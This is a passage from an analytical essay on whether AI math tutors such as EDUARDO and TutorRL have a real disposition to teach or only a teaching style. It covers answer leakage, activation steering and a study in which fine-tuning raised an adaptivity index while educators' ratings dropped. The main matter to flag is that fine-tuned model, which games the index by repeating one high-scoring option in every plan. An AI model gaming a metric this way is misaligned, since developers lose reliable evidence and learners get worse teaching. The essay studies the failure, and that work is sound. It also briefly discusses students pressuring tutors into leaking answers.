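With the plain prompt, the two models are given the same instructions and differ only in their weights, so the weights must account for the rise in scaffolding from 0.60 to 0.96. To that extent, Macina and colleagues are right that training internalised the behaviour. They also point out that the rubric barely changed EDUARDO's mix of teaching moves but changed the original model's a great deal.

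The scaffolding scores can't support much more than this, because EDUARDO started at 0.96 and the rubric could have added at most 0.04. Rigor had more room for improvement. The rubric raised EDUARDO's rigor score by 0.23 and the original model's by 0.29, which are 41% and 42% of the possible improvement. With so few situations, the close match is partly luck, but the rise of 0.23 probably isn't. At many moments when a student was ready for a challenge, EDUARDO could provide one but didn't until the prompt explained when to. A tutor with a general disposition to give students what they need would have depended less on the explanation.

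A mix of moves that stays stable after a change of wording is also ambiguous, because it could reflect either a firm disposition to teach well or a rigid habit. Macina and colleagues compared the mixes using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two mixes are identical. Leading models that had the rubric used fairly similar mixes. EDUARDO without the rubric was 0.24 from the centre of that group, the same distance as its original model with the rubric, while other models without it were 0.28 to 0.43 away. That is impressive for training that never used the rubric. However, the distance depends only on how often each move occurs, so a tutor could match the mix perfectly while making every move at a random moment.

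EDUARDO also writes much less hidden reasoning than its original model, roughly 155 tokens per turn against 970 with the plain prompt. The reward partly encouraged this. The tutor may have learned to recognise familiar situations quickly, or it may now skip working out what the student has misunderstood, and the token counts are consistent with both explanations.

These two prompts leave the most informative cases untested. A developer could remove the tutoring instructions, or ask EDUARDO for direct answers, and then compare how it replies to a child with homework and to an engineer who needs a number. If EDUARDO quizzed both, its training would have produced a style that it applies regardless of who is asking.

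### Changing the setting

The behaviour trained in TutorRL seems to disappear in a new setting. The tutors trained with a penalty leaked the solution in 5% to 25% of conversations in the paper's own test, but TutorRL-7B leaked it in 83% when Macina and colleagues ran the model in EDUARDO's environment.

But the model that TutorRL started from also leaked far more in EDUARDO's environment, in 93% of conversations instead of 29%. Nobody had retrained that model, so the rise must come from the test. The simulated student was the same model in both tests, and the problems were nearly the same. Several other things differed:

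- *The rules for leakage.* EDUARDO's are stricter, since they also count naming the key method too early.
- *The judge.* Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemma3-27B.
- *The instructions.* Macina and colleagues gave every tutor the same prompt, while TutorRL had trained with its own.
- *The length.* Conversations could run to 22 turns instead of 16, which gives a tutor more chances to leak.

Macina and colleagues also don't give the penalty that their copy of TutorRL trained with, and leakage varied a lot with the penalty.

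The comparison looks different in terms of odds. In EDUARDO's environment, the odds of leakage were about 13 to 1 for the original model and 4.9 to 1 for TutorRL, so training cut the odds by a factor of 2.7. In TutorRL's own test, training with $\lambda = 0.75$ cut the odds by a factor of 3.5. The effect of training may therefore have carried over fairly well to a setting where almost any model of this kind leaks. That would be evidence of a real but weak disposition, which is of little use to students because TutorRL still gave them the solution about five times out of six.

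Other results are more consistent with a style, in which replies look more like teaching without helping the student learn more. TutorRL's single replies in the middle of MathDial conversations scored 6.78 on Ped-RM, up from 5.75 for the original model, but the simulated student gained no more on new problems from TutorRL (0.13) than from the original model (0.14). However, this student's gains barely differ between good and bad tutors.

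The evidence that EDUARDO's behaviour carries over to new settings is stronger. It trained with Llama-3.1-8B as its student, mostly on problems well beyond primary school, but earned its high scaffolding score in replays of children's lessons with Gemini 3.7 Flash playing the student. However, the lessons were still in mathematics, and each replay lasted only a few turns.

### Letting the student press for the answer

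In the Tennessee trial, many real students tried to talk Khanmigo into giving them the answer. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) examines whether tutors instructed to withhold the final answer still do so when a student presses for it. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe prompted tutors as fragile under such requests and trained tutors as more stable.

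A low leakage rate under pressure would show that the tutor follows a rule, but not that it has a disposition to teach, since a tutor can get the rate to zero by refusing to help. Suppose two students write "just tell me how to do it", one who hasn't tried anything and one who has made three honest attempts and is close to tears. A teacher would treat them differently, perhaps asking the first for a guess and working through a similar problem with the second. Leakage rates should therefore be compared between students who need an explanation and students who don't, because a single average would hide the difference.

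EDUARDO's training instructions allow the tutor to give more help once a student has genuinely tried. But the simulated student was cooperative, so the tutor got little or no practice with students who beg, argue or pretend to have tried.

A model that gives in and supplies the answer may still have the disposition to teach. Earlier training to satisfy users may mask it, much as tiredness can lead a good teacher to hand over an answer at the end of the day.

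### Changing the learner

The most direct test keeps the setting fixed and changes only the learner. Borchers and Shou (2025) ran this test in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, using 75 moments from sessions with Lynnette, a rule-based program that teaches children to solve equations. Parents were helping their children in these sessions, and the language model suggested what the parent might say next. The prompt included the child's correct and incorrect steps, the available hints, the program's suggested next step and the skills involved.

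Borchers and Shou removed one of these pieces of information at a time and measured how much the suggestions changed. They converted each suggestion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the suggestions made with and without that piece. If a model makes no use of the child's mistakes, removing them from the prompt should not change its suggestions.

Across Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o, only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information produced a statistically significant change: Llama3-70B without the child's incorrect steps (p = 0.035). Even this result could easily be due to chance. If none of the models had adapted and the tests were independent, there would still be a 41% probability of at least one result that strong.

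However, the test makes adaptation hard to detect. It compares how much each suggestion changes when the child's mistake is removed with how much randomly paired suggestions differ, and most of those pairs come from different moments. To pass, a model has to change its suggestion by more than the typical difference between suggestions for different children, so a model that adapted modestly could fail. The models are also two years old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

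In the study, a model could get high quality scores for style without substance. An automatic classifier rated how well the suggestions handled errors and approved 68% of Llama3-8B's, compared with 55% of GPT-4o's and 47% of Llama3-70B's. Yet Llama3-8B sometimes produced garbled text, including a reply that repeated "but" several times, and it offered the required three suggestions only about a third of the time. The differences in approval are within the margins of error, but the classifier clearly did not penalise the smallest model for incoherence.

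Few tutoring studies check whether the tutor teaches different learners differently. Adak and colleagues found that 20 of the 88 studies they examined explicitly modelled the learner's state, and that 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did. They recommend testing this step separately, because a tutor given information about a student may not use it. They also cite work in which tutors that had to match a learner's level drifted from it over long conversations.

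The evidence from newer models is mixed. On TutorMoments, the detailed prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 vary its moves more between students who needed support and students who were ready for a challenge, but it did not have this effect on Claude Opus 4.8. Macina and colleagues don't report this comparison for EDUARDO, although it would be better evidence of whether the behaviour is a disposition than the overall mix of moves is.

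### Steering a model towards teaching moves

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. As it reads and writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Activation steering* adds a fixed list, the steering vector, to these activations while leaving the weights alone:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the push.

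For PIVOT, Fawzi and colleagues learned vectors for seven teaching moves, including asking for a justification, giving a hint, stating the answer and asking students how confident they are. The frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B, generated replies, and a second model labelled the move in each one. The researchers then trained each vector with a method similar to DPO to make its move more likely than the others.

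At a moderate steering strength, the model made the requested move in 89% of replies on MathDial and 81% on StudyChat, a set of university students' conversations that the researchers hadn't used to learn the vectors. The vectors also worked in the version of the model without assistant training, where success ranged from 64% for hints to 99% for questions about the student's own understanding. Pre-training had apparently supplied most of what the model needed to make these moves.

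This is close to pure mimicry. The vector for "ask for a justification" is the same for every student, so it pushes the model towards asking just as strongly when the student is lost as when the student is ready to explain. The model still fits the wording of its question to the conversation.

In PIVOT's user study, thirty mathematics teachers supplied the missing judgement by adjusting sliders for six of the moves until they liked the conversation with a simulated student. They often asked for justifications when the student was stuck or off track, and relied more on direct explanation when the student was passive. Twenty-two of them preferred the steered conversation to one without steering, and three preferred the unsteered one. The comparison was biased towards steering because the teachers had adjusted that version to their own taste, and the study didn't measure learning. Still, the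 model could carry out the moves when teachers chose which ones to use.

Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 21 human tutors from Eedi to get an average tutor. They then learned a vector from the average tutor's replies towards the replies that individual tutors wrote, with a separate strength for each tutor. In the middle of conversations, a judge model found the replies steered with this vector closer to the real tutor's style than the unsteered ones 58.7% of the time.

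Lee and colleagues describe the direction as running from warm, step-by-step support to simply getting the task done. Their examples fit this description, but all 21 tutors share the same vector, and its strength typically differs by only about 10% between them. Most of the steering is therefore the same for every tutor. No people judged the results.

In one of their examples, a student working out (1 + 3 × 4)/2 suggested "12 divided by 2", forgetting the 1. The real tutor, one of the most task-focused, gave a muddled explanation of why the 1 also mattered. The model, steered towards that tutor, replied "Yes" with a thumbs-up. The reply matched the tutor's brisk manner but confirmed the student's mistake. Adak and colleagues note, in discussing this kind of work, that keeping to a style isn't evidence that the learner benefits.

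### A score for adaptation that rose as the teaching got worse

If a model adapts too little, a developer might define a measure of adaptation and train the model on it. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried this in *The learner who does not learn* (October 2026).

The researchers generated 2,000 short descriptions of learners. For each learner, a model planned five learning activities and made five choices about each, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give. Each choice had four options, which for support ranged from directive guidance to leaving the learner in charge. Tables based on theories of learning gave each option a score from −1 to +1, depending on facts about the learner, such as what they already knew. The adaptivity index was the average of the 25 scores.

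Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.29. The researchers wanted to improve its 30 lowest-scoring plans but couldn't train Gemini, so they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 589 cases, including those 30, with the highest-scoring option filled in for every choice. Thirty-one graduate students with education degrees rated the old and new plans from 1 to 5 in two rounds. They also rated eight of Gemini's highest-scoring plans, which stayed the same. The students didn't know which plans had changed.

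| Plans | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with the lowest index, replaced after fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 with the highest index, unchanged | 0.59 | 0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The fine-tuned model had learned to choose one option for each decision and repeat it in all five activities. It did this in every plan, including plans for 200 learners it hadn't trained on. The form of the index explains why. For one decision, such as support, the score is

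$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5} f(a_t, c)$$

where $a_t$ is the option chosen for activity $t$, $c$ describes the learner, and $f$ is the score from the tables. The description $c$ stays the same throughout, and nothing in the formula compares one activity with another. The highest total therefore comes from finding the option with the highest $f$ and choosing it five times.

Suppose, for a beginner, directive guidance scores 0.6, coaching 0.4 and independent work −0.2 (these numbers are invented). A plan with five activities using directive guidance averages 0.6. A plan that fades support, with two guided activities, two coached ones and then independent work, averages 0.36. The second plan is better but gets a lower score, because the index scores the fifth activity as if the learner were still a beginner after the first four. More accurate scores for the individual options wouldn't fix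 this.

The index could rise even when the model adapted less on one of the five choices, the kind of thinking an activity should require. Before fine-tuning, Qwen varied this choice between learners. Afterwards, it chose repeated practice for all 200 new learners. The score for this choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, about what random choices would get, but gains on the other four choices outweighed the loss.

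When the researchers rescored the plans assuming that the learner progresses from one activity to the next, the new plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. The new scoring removed most of the reward for repetition, but the index still didn't match the educators' preferences.

### How much of the drop was repetition

Ratings fell sharply. Stricter grading is unlikely to explain the fall, because ratings of the eight unchanged plans stayed stable. Repetition probably explains only part of it. Two people coded the educators' comments on the new plans' weakest aspect and found complaints about monotony in 19% to 25% of them. Educators who complained about monotony gave an average rating of 2.2, while the others gave an average of 3.2, far below the original 4.46.

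The plans had also become impersonal. The explanations in the training examples came from a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the fine-tuned model copied 748 of its 750 explanations from that bank word for word. The share of words that also appeared in the learner's description fell from 21% to 3%. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the generic wording from that of the repeated choices. No educator rated Qwen's plans from before the fine-tuning, although they closely resembled Gemini's on the index and in the amount of repetition.

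The researchers conclude, probably correctly, that a measure can be valid for describing tutors and still be harmful to train on, and the formula shows how this can happen. But their own index wasn't clearly valid, because the educators rated its highest- and lowest-scoring plans about equally. Since 90% of those first ratings were 4 or 5, it's hard to know whether the index was wrong or the educators rated too generously for a difference to show.

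TutorRL's reward does not have the same form, although they also suggest that it does. TutorRL gives one reward for a whole conversation rather than an average over separately scored moves. EDUARDO's reward also covers a whole conversation but, like the index, leaves out the learner's progress over a sequence of tasks. In both cases, training removed the teaching that depends on that progress.

### What the weights revealed

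Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz then examined which weights the fine-tuning had changed. Depending on the version, 75% to 93% of the total change (measured by squared size) was in the output projection, the last step, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. Adjusted for matrix size, the change there was 18 to 30 times as large as in any of the model's 64 main blocks.

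They conclude that training changed the model's output but barely changed how it processed the case. The copied phrases support this, as does a comparison with other versions of the model, which they trained to improve one choice at a time while keeping the plan varied. In those versions, 41% to 80% of the change was in the output projection, so a larger share was in the rest of the network. A developer might therefore get deeper changes by using examples that a model can't satisfy by repeating itself.

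However, the size of a change in the weights is an imperfect guide to its effect, because a small change in an early layer can alter everything that follows. The researchers haven't yet removed parts of the update to see which behaviour disappears, and they trained each version only once. The fine-tuned model also still gave different learners different options on four of the five choices. Even a change confined to the last step can use information about the learner from earlier layers.

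In PIVOT, Fawzi and colleagues found that six of the seven teaching moves became less reliable when they removed their vectors from the early steered layers, but none did when they removed them from the late ones. So a model's choice of teaching move can form well before the final layers, and training could in principle change it at that earlier stage.

Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of TutorRL or EDUARDO. Macina and colleagues compared EDUARDO's replies under different prompts and concluded that its behaviour is in the weights. That comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning changed how the model interprets a student or mainly which replies it prefers.

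### Whether a model can want to teach

A teacher who wants students to learn not only behaves consistently but also looks for another approach when the usual one fails. A developer could test for something like this by forbidding a tutor's usual method. If EDUARDO were told not to ask questions, it might offer a worked example with one step missing, which would still leave the student some of the work, or it might fall back on explaining everything. A tutor that kept finding new ways to make different students do their own thinking would be acting as though it had the goal of teaching them, and saying that it "wants" them to learn would be a useful shorthand for predicting what it does next.

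No test described here comes close to showing that the trained behaviour is a disposition rather than a style. Even a tutor that passed a test that did show this wouldn't have shown that it wants anything the way a person does, because behaviour can show how flexibly a system pursues a result but not whether the system cares about the result or experiences anything.

The reward doesn't show whether the behaviour is a disposition or a style either, because the trained tutor need not contain any representation of the reward. For example, the version of EDUARDO without the gates was trained on learning gain but still usually gave away the solution, so it hadn't acquired a preference for teaching over telling.

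Asking the tutor what it wants wouldn't help much in telling a disposition from a style. A language model can write "I want you to understand this" because people write such sentences, and a developer could make it do so more often by rewarding a warm tone. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz cite research showing that models' explanations of their own reasoning often don't match the computations behind their answers. So a tutor's account of why it asked a question is weak evidence of the reason, and its account of what it wants is probably weaker.
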